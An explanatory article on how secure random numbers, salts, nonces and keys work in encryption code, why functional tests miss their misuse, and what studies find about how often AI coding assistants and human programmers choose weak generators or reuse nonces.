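# Randomness, Nonces and Keys in Code Written by AI Coding Assistants

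## What secure random numbers, nonces and keys require

Programs that encrypt data, issue login tokens or store passwords depend on a few values that must be secret, unpredictable or unique. Well-tested libraries supply the encryption algorithms, but the application that calls the library usually supplies these values, and a bad one can remove the protection while the program still works. Much of the code that supplies them is now written by coding assistants, which are language models that write or edit code, either as suggestions in an editor or as agents that also run commands. Whoever produces or approves that code needs to know what each value requires and why ordinary tests don't reveal mistakes.

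### A program that encrypts a file

The Python program below encrypts the contents of a file under a password and decrypts them again. Its choices are sound.

```python
import hashlib, secrets
from cryptography.hazmat.primitives.ciphers.aead import AESGCM

def make_key(password, salt):
    return hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", password.encode(), salt, 600_000)

def encrypt(data, password):
    salt = secrets.token_bytes(16)
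    key = make_key(password, salt)
    nonce = secrets.token_bytes(12)
    return salt + nonce + AESGCM(key).encrypt(nonce, data, None)

def decrypt(blob, password):
    salt, nonce, body = blob[:16], blob[16:28], blob[28:]
    return AESGCM(make_key(password, salt)).decrypt(nonce, body, None)
```

`AESGCM` does the encryption. AES is a block cipher, a function that uses a secret key to scramble a fixed-size block reversibly. Anyone who has the key can decrypt. GCM is a way of applying AES to a message of any length, and it provides authenticated encryption, which hides the contents and detects tampering. If someone alters one byte of the encrypted file or types the wrong password, `decrypt` raises an error instead of returning garbage.

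How hard a key is to guess depends on its entropy, which is measured in bits. A value that a program picks with equal probability from 2^n possibilities has n bits of entropy, and an attacker may need up to 2^n guesses to find it. Entropy depends on how a value was generated, so its length or appearance can be misleading. A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 38 bits of entropy. The program turns such a password into a 256-bit key, but the key still has no more than about 38 bits of entropy, because an attacker can guess passwords and run `make_key` on each one. Passwords that people invent themselves are easier to guess than random letters.

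That weakness is why `make_key` is deliberately slow. It uses PBKDF2, a key derivation function that turns a password and a salt into a key by repeating a hash computation 600,000 times. A user hardly notices the delay, but an attacker with a list of N likely passwords has to compute 600,000 × N repetitions. The salt is a random value that the program stores openly beside the encrypted data. It makes the same password give a different key for each file, so the attacker has to repeat all this work for every file and cannot prepare the results in advance.

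Both the salt and the nonce come from `secrets`, Python's interface to a cryptographic generator. Computers mostly produce random-looking numbers with a pseudorandom number generator, which computes its entire output from a starting value called the seed. MITRE's *CWE-330*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, distinguishes two kinds. Statistical generators have useful statistical properties, but their output is highly predictable. Cryptographic generators produce output that an attacker cannot feasibly distinguish from true randomness. Python's `random` and JavaScript's `Math.random` are statistical, or general-purpose, generators, which suit simulations and games. Even a cryptographic generator needs an unpredictable seed. A constant seed produces the same output every time, and a seed taken from the clock leaves an attacker few possibilities to try. The operating system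 normally supplies a suitable seed.

The nonce is a value that a program must use only once with a given key. It need not be secret, and `encrypt` writes it into the file. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) stresses that uniqueness is the most important requirement for AES-GCM, because a repeat under the same key exposes relations between the messages and lets an attacker forge new ones. Older code often uses a different mode, CBC, which combines each block of the message with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. The first block has no predecessor, so the program supplies an initialization vector (IV) instead. An IV plays a similar role to a nonce, but according to MITRE's *CWE-329*, even IVs that never repeat break CBC's security if an attacker can predict them. A counter is predictable, so it can be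 unsafe as a CBC IV even when it works well as a GCM nonce.

### Wrong choices that still decrypt

If someone replaces the random salt with a constant, decryption still works, but all the files that a user encrypts under one password now share a key. An attacker can also work through a list of common passwords once and use the results against every user. If someone lowers the iteration count from 600,000 to 1, the program and its tests run faster, but an attacker needs 600,000 times less computation for each password guess.

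The nonce is harder to check, because a reviewer cannot judge that line of code on its own. If each file has a fresh salt, it also has a fresh key, so even a constant nonce is used only once with each key. But key derivation is slow, and an obvious optimisation is to derive the key once and encrypt a whole folder with it. After that change, the encryption call is the same and every file still decrypts, but a constant nonce now repeats under the same key for every file, as does a random nonce that the program generates before the loop instead of inside it.

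Many programs use a random key instead of a password. In Python, `secrets.token_bytes(32)` and `random.randbytes(32)` both return 32 bytes that AES accepts as a key, but only `secrets.token_bytes` uses a cryptographic generator, so only its output is unpredictable to an attacker. A key pasted into the source code as a literal is a hardcoded secret. Every copy of the program has the same key, and anyone who can read the code or reverse-engineer the application can read it.

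A stricter language catches few of these mistakes. Rust's compiler checks the sizes of the key and the nonce, but Elsayed and colleagues point out that it cannot check whether a nonce is unique across calls.

Functional tests pass the flawed versions for a reason that a short formula makes plain. Write E for encryption and D for decryption, with key K, nonce N and message M. The property that a functional test checks is

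D(K, N, E(K, N, M)) = M, for every K, N and M.

The equation holds for every K and N, even a key that is publicly known and a nonce of twelve zero bytes, because it places no condition on where K and N came from.

Whether encryption is secure depends on what an attacker can learn. *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) uses the standard definition, indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA), which is a game. A referee holds the key and secretly flips a coin. The attacker submits as many pairs of equal-length messages as they like. The referee returns the encryption of the first message in every pair if the coin landed heads, and of the second if it landed tails. The scheme is secure if the attacker cannot identify the result of the flip noticeably more often than by guessing.

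An attacker can win this game in two queries against any scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same output. The attacker submits the pair (A, A) and then the pair (A, B). If the two replies match, the coin was heads. Secure encryption must therefore be random or keep some state, such as a counter, and a constant nonce or IV is insecure when the key stays the same. ECB, the simplest mode, fails for the same reason, because it encrypts each block separately using only the key, so equal blocks give equal output.

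Encrypting the same file twice and checking that the results differ can catch a few of these flaws. With the program above, that test fails only if the salt and the nonce are both constant, and it passes if they come from a generator seeded from the clock. Statistical checks on the output cannot show that the values are secure either, because general-purpose generators are also designed to produce output with good statistics. A test that compares the encrypted file with a stored expected result can pass only if the salt and nonce never change, so the sound program fails it.

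Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, explain the difficulty in similar terms. A cryptographic bug in an application breaks a complex invariant instead of crashing the program, and triggering it may take a carefully built input. The algorithms are easier to test, because the US standards institute NIST publishes test vectors, which pair fixed inputs with the correct outputs. But many vectors contain only plain English letters and digits, and they missed a recurring bug in password-hashing code that appeared only with other characters. Because their inputs are fixed, test vectors also cannot show whether an application chooses its own inputs well.

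### The flaws in the CWE catalogue

Studies usually label these flaws with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, lists 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Six entries cover most of what researchers count in assistants' code.

| Entry | Name in the catalogue | Example from the file-encryption program |
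|---|---|---|
| CWE-321 | Use of Hard-coded Cryptographic Key | A key in the source code as a literal |
| CWE-323 | Reusing a Nonce, Key Pair in Encryption | One nonce for a whole folder under one key |
| CWE-329 | Generation of Predictable IV with CBC Mode | None as it stands; an all-zero IV if it used CBC |
| CWE-330 | Use of Insufficiently Random Values | Any guessable value where security needs an unguessable one |
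| CWE-338 | Use of Cryptographically Weak Pseudo-Random Number Generator | A key from `random.randbytes` |
| CWE-798 | Use of Hard-coded Credentials | Any password or key in the source code |

Nonce reuse belongs under MITRE's *CWE-323*, where the rule is that nonces are for the present occasion and only once. The harm it describes is mainly replay, where an attacker resends an old message, and this understates the danger for the schemes that modern code uses. Some studies file nonce reuse under CWE-329, which concerns CBC mode. Elsayed and colleagues do so for three of their detection rules, although they tested only AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, two authenticated encryption schemes that don't use CBC. The label doesn't affect their counts, but anyone who adds up "CWE-329" across papers will mix two different flaws.

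CWE-330 is the broad parent of CWE-338, and MITRE discourages using it to classify real vulnerabilities when a narrower entry fits. In a study, "CWE-330" may refer to a general-purpose generator, a bad seed or no random source at all. MITRE also warns, in a note on both CWE-329 and CWE-338, that standards documents and cryptography papers share no common definition of randomness or entropy.

MITRE's *CWE-321* covers only hard-coded cryptographic keys. It is a child of *CWE-798*, which also covers hard-coded passwords, so a count of CWE-798 weaknesses can include a database password that has nothing to do with encryption.

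### How an assistant produces such code

A language model learns to write code from enormous amounts of existing code, most of it public. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes one training collection, The Stack, whose first version held six terabytes of source files in 358 programming languages. It also notes that outsiders can find out little about the data behind most models. A model learns from such material which lines tend to follow which, and further training teaches it to follow instructions in ordinary language. It writes code by continuing the text it is given in a way that fits both the learned patterns and the request. A common pattern can be insecure, and this process doesn't separate secure patterns from insecure ones unless the developers add training for that purpose.

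Ji and colleagues observe that the standard benchmarks for coding assistants score code on whether it works. HumanEval, for example, tests whether answers to 164 Python problems are functionally correct. An assistant that wrote the file-encryption program with a constant salt would get full marks on such a test.

The information available to a coding assistant depends on how the programmer uses it. In code completion, the oldest arrangement, the programmer types `nonce =` and the assistant proposes the rest of the line. Most of its information comes from the surrounding file, so if that file already imports `random`, a call to `random` is a natural continuation.

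Suppose a programmer in a chat asks an assistant for a function that encrypts a file with a password. The request doesn't specify a salt, nonce, iteration count, library or encryption mode, so the assistant chooses them all, and the programmer may not know that these choices had to be made.

An agent works inside a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. It reads files, edits several of them, runs commands and revises its work when something fails. It can use any sound encryption helper that the project already has, but it may also build on a placeholder key it finds in a configuration file. The failures it responds to are largely compiler errors and failing tests, and the flaws above cause neither, so passing the round-trip test does not show whether the agent's nonces are safe.

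### The same mistakes in human-written code

Since models learn from code that people wrote, the record of human programmers is the natural background for theirs. It is poor.

Egele and colleagues downloaded 145,095 applications from Google's Android store between May and July 2012. About a tenth used cryptographic functions beyond those in a few common third-party libraries. Their static analyser, CryptoLint, looks for flaws in code without running it. It traces the key, IV or seed used in each encryption call back to its sources and raises an alarm if every source is a constant. It also checks the encryption mode and the iteration count. Of the 11,748 applications it managed to analyse, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one of six rules.

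| Flaw | Applications | Share of 11,748 |
|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 7,656 | 65% |
| Constant encryption key | 3,644 | 31% |
| Constant IV in CBC mode | 1,932 | 16% |
| Fewer than 1,000 iterations in key derivation | 1,636 | 14% |
| Constant seed for the cryptographic generator | 1,629 | 14% |
| Constant salt | 1,574 | 13% |

ECB was the most common fault, and much of its use came from a default. In 5,656 applications, the programmer specified only AES or another block cipher, and the Android library used ECB. Another 2,000 applications specified ECB explicitly. Of the applications with faults, 3,033 broke only the ECB rule. The other 7,294, or 62% of all applications studied, had at least one fault in keys, IVs, salts, iteration counts or seeds.

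These counts are too low in one respect, because CryptoLint catches only constant IVs and misses those that vary but that an attacker can predict. Egele and colleagues found such a case by hand in the published history of an open-source password manager, whose developer spent two years trying to get the encryption right. Early versions used ECB. A later version used CBC with an IV fixed in the source code, and only two random bytes in front of each password made the ciphertexts vary. The developer then began to generate IVs at random, but took them from the ordinary generator instead of the cryptographic one.

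Some of the alarms certainly identified real vulnerabilities. One flagged game, with at least 50 million installations, encrypted its network traffic under a constant key, and the researchers decrypted that traffic with the key that CryptoLint had extracted from the application. Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* describes a later study with Crylogger, a tool that monitors an application's cryptographic calls while it runs. The researchers reverse-engineered 28 applications by hand and found 14 vulnerable, some only to an attacker who already had extra privileges on the phone. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) examined how valid and severe such findings are, which earlier studies had not done. It found misuse in 88.1% of 936 open-source Java applications and looked closely at alarms that are technically correct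 but harmless where they occur. A constant nonce would be harmless, for example, if the program used the key only once. Because this count covers public source code, it is probably the closest to what models train on. It makes human misuse a plausible origin for misuse by assistants, but does not show that any particular flaw came from there.

Lazar and colleagues sorted 269 cryptographic entries, dated January 2011 to May 2014, from the public CVE database, which records flaws in specific products. Cryptographic libraries accounted for 17% of the cases, and the applications around them for the other 83%, or 223 cases. In 79 of those 223, the application had failed to encrypt the data at all or had written it to a log unencrypted, so the 83% overstates library misuse, although people often quote it as that share. Another 42 were missing or inadequate checks of the certificates that identify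 a server. Keys and randomness accounted for 45, about a fifth, made up of 25 hard-coded keys, 16 random number generators with guessable seeds, two uses of general-purpose generators and two weak keys. The database holds only flaws that people noticed and reported, so these counts do not measure how often such flaws occur.

The 88% is a poor benchmark for assistants because the studies of assistants measured different things. Elsayed and colleagues, for example, found flaws in 57% of the compiled Rust programs that their three models wrote. Each of those programs performed a single small task, whereas an Android application is a large piece of software, and one fault anywhere puts it in the 88%. The prompts also specified AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305, which makes ECB, the most common fault on Android, unlikely. Both differences favour the assistants. A third counts against them, because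 the Rust analyser treats careless error handling around encryption calls as a vulnerability and CryptoLint has no such rule. A fair comparison would give people and assistants the same task and score both with the same rules.

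## Choosing a source of randomness

The salt, nonce and key in the file-encryption program all start as random bytes, and so do session tokens, password-reset links and wallet recovery phrases. Generating such a value involves four choices, often made in a single line of code: which generator to call, what seeds it, how to turn its output into the characters or range the program needs, and what to do if the secure source is missing. One mistake in these choices can let an attacker guess the value in half a minute, while another that looks just as careless removes only a fraction of a bit of entropy.

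### The generator

Any value that an attacker must not be able to guess should come from a cryptographic generator. Four of the five languages below include one in the standard library, and Rust has one in widely used packages.

| Language | Safe for secrets | Unsafe for secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `secrets.token_bytes`, `secrets.token_urlsafe`, `secrets.choice`, `os.urandom` | `random.choice`, `random.randint`, `random.randbytes` |
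| JavaScript | `crypto.getRandomValues`; in Node.js also `crypto.randomBytes`, `crypto.randomInt` | `Math.random` |
| Java | `java.security.SecureRandom` | `java.util.Random`, `Math.random`, `ThreadLocalRandom` |
| Go | `crypto/rand` | `math/rand`, `math/rand/v2` |
| Rust | `OsRng`, `getrandom` | `SmallRng`, `XorShiftRng`, `StdRng::seed_from_u64` |

Safe and unsafe calls can look almost the same, as with Python's `secrets.choice` and `random.choice`. In Go, the packages `crypto/rand` and `math/rand` are both called `rand` in the code, so a reviewer may have to check the import line at the top of the file to tell which one a call uses.

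A test case in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows how natural this mistake can look. The prompt asks for a Python function that returns a new session token for a user who has just logged in. The secure answer is `secrets.token_urlsafe(length)`. The failure example instead joins 32 letters and digits picked by `random.choices`. That token appears to have about 190 bits of entropy, but Python's `random` computes every value from an internal state. Every user who logs in receives some of its output, and anyone who collects enough of that output can work out the state and predict later values.

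### The seed

A pseudorandom generator computes all its output from the seed, so a seed with S possible values gives output with at most log₂ S bits of entropy, however long the output is.

Suppose a program seeds a generator with the current time in whole seconds and then draws a 256-bit key. An attacker who knows only the year has this many seeds to try:

365 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 31,536,000 ≈ 2^25

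The attacker computes the key for each second and tries to decrypt with it. With authenticated encryption, only the right key decrypts without an error. At a million attempts a second, searching a whole year takes about 32 seconds. If a file's date reveals the day, only 86,400 candidates remain. If the clock counts milliseconds, a year has about 2^35 candidates, and trying them all takes under nine hours at the same speed. Hashing the time first makes the seed look random but adds no candidates.

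A cryptographic generator has the same limit. Rust's `StdRng` uses a sound algorithm, but `seed_from_u64` expands a single 64-bit number into the whole seed, and programmers often pass a constant such as 42. Elsayed and colleagues' analyser therefore flags that call along with the weak generators. Java's `SecureRandom` seeds itself by default, and problems begin when the code supplies its own seed, as some of the Android applications from 2012 did. Fixed seeds are useful for making tests repeatable, but code that produces secrets should not set a seed.

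### The alphabet

Tokens often consist of letters and digits, which gives 62 characters to choose from. A common shortcut takes a random byte, divides it by 62 and uses the remainder to pick the character. A byte has 256 values, and 256 = 4 × 62 + 8, so the choice is slightly uneven. Five byte values lead to each of the first eight characters, and four lead to each of the other 54. The entropy of one character is

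H = −8 × (5/256) × log₂(5/256) − 54 × (4/256) × log₂(4/256) ≈ 5.950 bits.

An even choice gives log₂ 62 ≈ 5.954 bits. Over a token of 22 characters, the shortcut loses about 0.1 bit out of 131.

This average slightly overstates the shortcut's security, because a sensible attacker tries the likeliest tokens first. Each of the eight favoured characters has probability 5/256, or 5.678 bits, so each of the likeliest 22-character tokens is as hard to guess as a random value of about 125 bits. That is still far beyond any search. A program can remove the bias by discarding byte values 248 to 255 and drawing again, and `secrets.choice` and Node's `crypto.randomInt` already avoid it. The fix is easy, but much less urgent than fixing a clock seed. The main exception is the secret random number inside each ECDSA digital signature, where a small bias over many signatures can reveal the private key,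 so application code should leave generating that number to the signing library.

A different conversion mistake is much more serious. Python's `secrets.token_hex(16)` returns 32 hexadecimal characters, each carrying only four bits. If a program cuts that text to 16 characters and uses them directly as a 16-byte AES key, the key has 64 bits of entropy instead of 128, and AES still runs without an error.

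### A missing source

Some programs run where the secure generator doesn't exist, such as in an old browser or an unusual mobile runtime. The safe response is to stop with an error, because keys from a weaker generator still look normal. Python's `secrets` raises an error in this case, and since version 1.24 Go's `crypto/rand` ends the whole program if the operating system cannot supply random bytes.

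Unciphered's *Randstorm* describes how early versions of BitcoinJS, a JavaScript library for Bitcoin wallets, relied on another library, JSBN. JSBN looked for a browser function called `window.crypto.random`. Netscape Navigator 4 had that function, but the browsers people used to create wallets between 2011 and 2015 did not. The call failed silently and the code gathered its entropy from `Math.random` instead, so the secure path visible in the source never ran.

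The same fault is easy to write today. In Python, a `try` block calls `secrets` and an `except` block falls back to `random`. Tests on a developer's machine never run the `except` block because the secure source is present there.

### A weak generator inside a library

A program can also get a weak generator from its cryptography library. A flaw that the blockchain security firm Coinspect named Ill Bloom in July 2026 let thieves empty cryptocurrency wallets whose recovery phrases were predictable. A recovery phrase is a list of words that encodes a random number, from which the wallet computes its private keys. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the phrases looked random. Coinspect had to trace the affected wallet programs through payment records, GitHub searches for matching code and reverse engineering of closed-source apps.

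In August, Coinspect traced the thefts to `CryptoJS.lib.WordArray.random()`, a function added to the JavaScript library CryptoJS 12 years earlier. The Hacker News' *CryptoJS Weak RNG Behind $5.7 Million in Drains* (2026) reports that at least $5.7 million was stolen in two sweeps since late May. Aviatrix lists the five applications confirmed to be affected: RRWallet, Bexo Wallet, NanChat, Bitcoin Libre and Milo.

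The fault was in the seed. According to *CVE-2026-71851 Detail*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the function used a home-made variant of a known general-purpose generator and seeded it from `Math.random`. A request for 128 bits could produce only about 2^39 different values, and a request for 256 bits only about 2^47. At the million guesses a second assumed above, trying all 2^39 values takes about six days. Version 3.1.2-4 introduced the flaw, which stayed in nearly every 3.x release until version 4.0.0 fixed it. Upgrading protects only new phrases, so owners of existing wallets have to move their money to a wallet with a new phrase.

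People introduced this flaw long before coding assistants existed, but any program that calls the function in an affected version inherits it, whether a person or an assistant wrote the call. A reviewer is unlikely to catch it by reading the code, because the function belongs to a cryptography library and a search of the application's own files for `Math.random` finds nothing. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-71851* explains that an application is affected only if it uses this function for security-sensitive values, so having the library installed does no harm by itself. None of these accounts attributes the wallet code to an assistant, and there seems to be no published count of how often assistants choose CryptoJS.

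Trust Wallet had a similar problem in 2018. SECBIT's *Trust Wallet's Fomo3D Summer* (2024) traced it to `trezor-crypto`, the library that generated the random numbers for recovery phrases in the wallet's iPhone app.

### How often assistants choose a weak generator

For *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), Fu, Liang and colleagues searched GitHub for files whose comments or project descriptions credited an AI assistant. They kept 733 files, 419 in Python and 314 in JavaScript. Of these, 672 were credited to GitHub Copilot and the rest to CodeWhisperer or Codeium. The journal version appeared in 2025, but most of the code dates from 2022 and 2023, so the results reflect early assistants rather than current ones.

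Fu and colleagues ran the static analyser CodeQL on every file, added Bandit for Python and ESLint for JavaScript, and removed false alarms by hand. They found 628 weaknesses in 200 files. The most common was CWE-330 (insufficiently random values), with 114 cases, or 18% of the total. Code injection came second with 62.

Bandit probably explains much of that ranking, because it flags ordinary calls to Python's `random` whatever the value is for, while the JavaScript tools have no such blanket rule for `Math.random`. CWE-330 ranked first in the Python files but outside the top five in the JavaScript files, and the counts imply that at least 103 of the 114 cases were in Python. Fu and colleagues also found the weakness concentrated in game code, which they attributed to complex logic and player input. A simpler explanation is that games use random numbers for things like dice rolls, where `random`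 is appropriate. Their manual check should have removed such harmless uses, but the prominence of games suggests that some remained, so the 114 cases are better treated as code to check than as confirmed guessable secrets.

Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a stricter definition in *WildCode Revisited*. They counted a weak generator as a flaw only if a manual review showed that the value served a security purpose. Among real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, they found 3,032 that contained random-number code. Only 17 cases met their definition of a flaw, 15 in Java and two in Python, which they judged much better than the results for other flaws.

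That judgement is too generous, because most code that uses random numbers doesn't need a secure generator. The failure rate should count only the programs that did need one. If 100 of the 3,032 conversations called for a secure value, the failure rate would be 17%, and if 1,000 did, it would be under 2%. The rate also differed widely by language, from about 0.07% of the 2,810 Python snippets that used random numbers to 10% of the 150 Java ones. Either ChatGPT was far worse at this in Java, or its Java users asked for passwords and tokens much more often.

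Newer counts from repositories do not rank CWE-330, the use of insufficiently random values, first as Fu and colleagues did. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) used only CodeQL to analyze 7,703 files collected from GitHub in February 2024, most of which credited ChatGPT. CWE-330 is in none of its top-five lists. Those lists include problems such as unused variables, so a fair number of randomness flaws could still rank just below the top five. But the absence of CWE-330 from the lists when Bandit was not used is consistent with the suspicion about Bandit.

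Studies of coding agents look at pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five agents with those from people and found no class of weakness that was more common in the agents' code overall. The counts for weak cryptography pointed in that direction but were too small to support a conclusion. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 675 such pull requests by agents and identified slow regular expressions, injection flaws and unsafe file paths as frequent problems, but not randomness. Neither result gives a rate for weak random number generators.

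*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) comes closest to a fair comparison between models and human programmers. It took the descriptions of 285,249 Python functions that people had published on GitHub, had three models write each function from its description, and ran the static analyser Semgrep on the human version and the three generated ones. The models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, are old.

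| Author of the Python functions | CWE-330 findings | Per 1,000 functions | Share of the author's security findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 1,300 | 4.6 | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 2,000 | 7.0 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | about 1,900 | 6.7 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | about 1,900 | 6.7 | 6% |

The models had roughly one and a half times as many findings for bad random numbers as people did. Their security findings of all kinds were higher by a similar factor, so they were not especially prone to this problem. Semgrep matches patterns in the text of the code, so these counts include harmless uses, though the same rules applied to every author. The comparison also favours people because they wrote their functions inside a project, where a secure helper might already exist, while the models saw only a description.

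### When the task is not about randomness

Two results from 2026 look much better. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues found no misuse in the Java programs that GPT-5.5 wrote to generate random numbers for cryptography. Elsayed and colleagues found no weak generator in the 56 Rust programs that compiled, though a sample that small could contain no cases even if the true rate were as high as about 5%.

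One explanation for the gap is that models choose well when a task is about randomness or encryption, and less well when a token or identifier is a small part of a larger task. The need for security is explicit when a user asks for a secure random number, but not when a user asks for a page that invites new users, even though the invitation code must be unguessable.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect and can be read two ways. Fu and colleagues gave Copilot Chat, a chat assistant based on GPT-4, code with 55 known CWE-330 cases. When they asked whether the code had a security weakness and told the assistant to fix it, it removed 13 of the cases. When they included the analyser's warnings, it removed 54. This seems to support the explanation, because the assistant could write the secure call but mostly did so only after something had drawn attention to the random number. But if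 many of the 55 cases were harmless uses such as dice rolls, leaving them alone was correct, and the warnings only prompted unnecessary changes.

The two good results don't fit the explanation neatly either. In the Rust study, the task was encryption, and generating the random nonce and key was just part of it. Twenty-one of the 56 programs came from a prompt that named only the algorithm and the library and gave no security advice, yet none of them contained a weak generator. The standard way to use both Rust libraries takes the nonce from `OsRng`, so the models may have just followed that pattern. In the Java study, the older model Llama-3.3-70B had clean results only for asymmetric encryption and digital signatures, so it must have made some mistakes in the random-number task, even though that task was entirely about randomness.

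*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) includes a small counterexample, a program written by a Mistral model for logging in through another service. The program imports Python's `secrets` module even though random values are a minor part of the task. One program cannot establish how often models do this, but it shows that a model can choose the right source of randomness without being asked about it.

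No published experiment appears to test the explanation directly, by having the same model write the same function with and without being told that the value must be unguessable. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* comes close. One of its prompts is for an "unpredictable" character for a "security-sensitive reset token", while its session-token prompt has no such wording. But the two prompts are for different functions, and the models had extra training towards the secure answer, so they are a poor guide to ordinary assistants.

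The surrounding code may matter as much as the wording of the request. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested current coding agents on identical tasks in projects whose existing code was either secure or flawed. On tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure results was 35.4% lower on average when similar code elsewhere in the project was flawed. In new web applications, flawed neighbouring code lowered the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4% compared with having no neighbouring code. Telling the agents to be careful about existing code reduced the copying of flaws but did not stop it.

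The flaws that Sun and colleagues tested did not include weak random numbers, so applying their result to a project that already makes its tokens with `random` is a reasonable guess. When the researchers asked the agents to review the flawed code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases.

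## Keeping nonces unique

A good generator is not enough to make a nonce safe, because whether the nonce repeats also depends on everything else that encrypts with the same key, including other copies of the program and earlier runs.

### What a repeated nonce gives away

AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305 both turn the key and nonce into a long run of random-looking bits called the keystream. They combine it with the message by XOR, written ⊕, which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. If a program encrypts two messages, M₁ and M₂, under the same key and nonce, both get the same keystream S:

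C₁ = M₁ ⊕ S and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ S

Any value XORed with itself gives zeros, so S cancels out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = M₁ ⊕ M₂

Anyone who holds the two encrypted messages can compute the left side without the key. The result shows where the messages agree, and someone who knows one message can work out the other, up to the length of the shorter one. Attackers can often learn one easily, because applications encrypt standard emails, fixed file headers, text the attacker submitted and similar content.

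Reusing a nonce in GCM harms more than the messages that share it, because it can also break GCM's protection against tampering for the whole key. GCM attaches an authentication tag to each message and computes every tag under a given key with the same secret value, the hash subkey. NIST's *Special Publication 800-38D*, the 2007 standard for GCM, warns that a repeated nonce will probably let an attacker determine this subkey. The attacker can then replace an encrypted message with a forgery that passes the check. If they know the original text, they can also choose what the forgery decrypts to. The subkey depends only on the key, so switching to fresh nonces doesn't fix the problem, and the owner has to replace the key. NIST considers nonce uniqueness almost as important as keeping the key secret.

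ChaCha20-Poly1305 computes a separate authentication key for each nonce, so a repeat allows forgeries only under that nonce. The keystream problem is the same.

### Random nonces and the 2^32 limit

The standard requires that the chance of ever using one nonce and key on two different inputs be no more than 2^-32, about one in four billion. The simplest way to meet it is to draw 96 random bits for every message, as the file-encryption program does. Random values can still repeat by chance. Among n messages there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^-96, so the chance of at least one repeat is roughly

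p ≈ n²/2 × 2^-96 = n² / 2^97.

For n = 2^32 messages, this gives 2^64 / 2^97 = 2^-33, half the permitted maximum. Doubling the number of messages quadruples the risk.

| Messages under one key | Chance of a repeated 96-bit nonce |
|---|---|
| 2^20 (about a million) | 2^-57 |
| 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) | 2^-33 |
| 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) | 2^-17, or 1 in 131,000 |
| 2^48 (about 281 trillion) | 39% |

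NIST therefore limits each key to 2^32 messages with random nonces, counted across every machine that has the key. Someone encrypting personal files will never get near that limit, but a service that encrypts 1,000 messages a second reaches it in about 50 days. The docs.rs page *AeadCore*, which documents a Rust encryption interface, repeats the limit and warns that real systems can reach it.

The arithmetic holds only if the random bits are independent. Suppose a program seeds its generator with a random 32-bit number each time it starts. Two runs with the same seed produce the same nonces in the same order. After 65,536 runs, the chance that at least two shared a seed is 39%. A badly seeded generator is therefore unsafe for GCM nonces too, even though they don't need to be secret.

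### Counters, restarts and copies

A counter cannot repeat by chance, and it can provide nonces for far more than 2^32 messages. The Python class below gives every message a new nonce.

```python
class Sealer:
    def __init__(self, key):
        self.aead = AESGCM(key)
        self.count = 0

    def seal(self, data):
        self.count += 1
        nonce = self.count.to_bytes(12, "big")
        return nonce + self.aead.encrypt(nonce, data, None)
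```

A test that seals the same data twice and checks that the results differ will pass, but the class's safety depends on where `key` comes from. If the program creates a random key each time it starts, the counter can safely start over. If it loads the key from a configuration file, the first message after every restart uses nonce 1 again with the same key. A test can catch this by building two `Sealer` objects with the same key and comparing their first nonces.

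Extra copies of a service cause the same failure without a restart. When traffic rises, a hosting platform may start a second copy, which loads the same key and also counts from 1. Saving the counter in a database that all copies share solves both problems unless someone restores the database from a backup. The counter then returns to an earlier value while the key stays the same, and the service reissues every nonce it has used since the backup.

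To keep copies from reusing nonces, NIST suggests using the first 32 bits of the nonce to identify the device and the other 64 as its counter. To avoid reuse after a restart, a program can save a number ahead of the one it is using. For example, it might save 1,000 before it uses 0 to 999, then save 2,000 before it continues. After a crash, it resumes from the saved number. If a module cannot recover its place after losing power, the standard requires it to stop encrypting until it has a new key. A new key is also the safe choice after restoring a backup, because the saved number in the backup is out of date.

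Gueron (2026) observes in *DNDK-GCM*, a draft design for longer nonces, that systems commonly use random nonces because keeping track of counters is often burdensome or error-prone. According to *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a list of vulnerabilities by type from Luxembourg's CIRCL, the routing-security program Krill reused the nonces of its encrypted login tokens across restarts, so any user who could log in could forge an administrator's token. The vulnerability was published in November 2026, and CIRCL's summary does not attribute the code to an assistant.

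### Designs that tolerate mistakes

A repeated nonce does less damage in some encryption schemes. *AES-GCM-SIV* (Gueron, Langley and Lindell, 2019) specifies one that computes the tag from the nonce and the whole message, then uses the tag as the starting point for the keystream. Two different messages therefore get different keystreams even with the same nonce, and a repeat reveals only whether two messages were identical.

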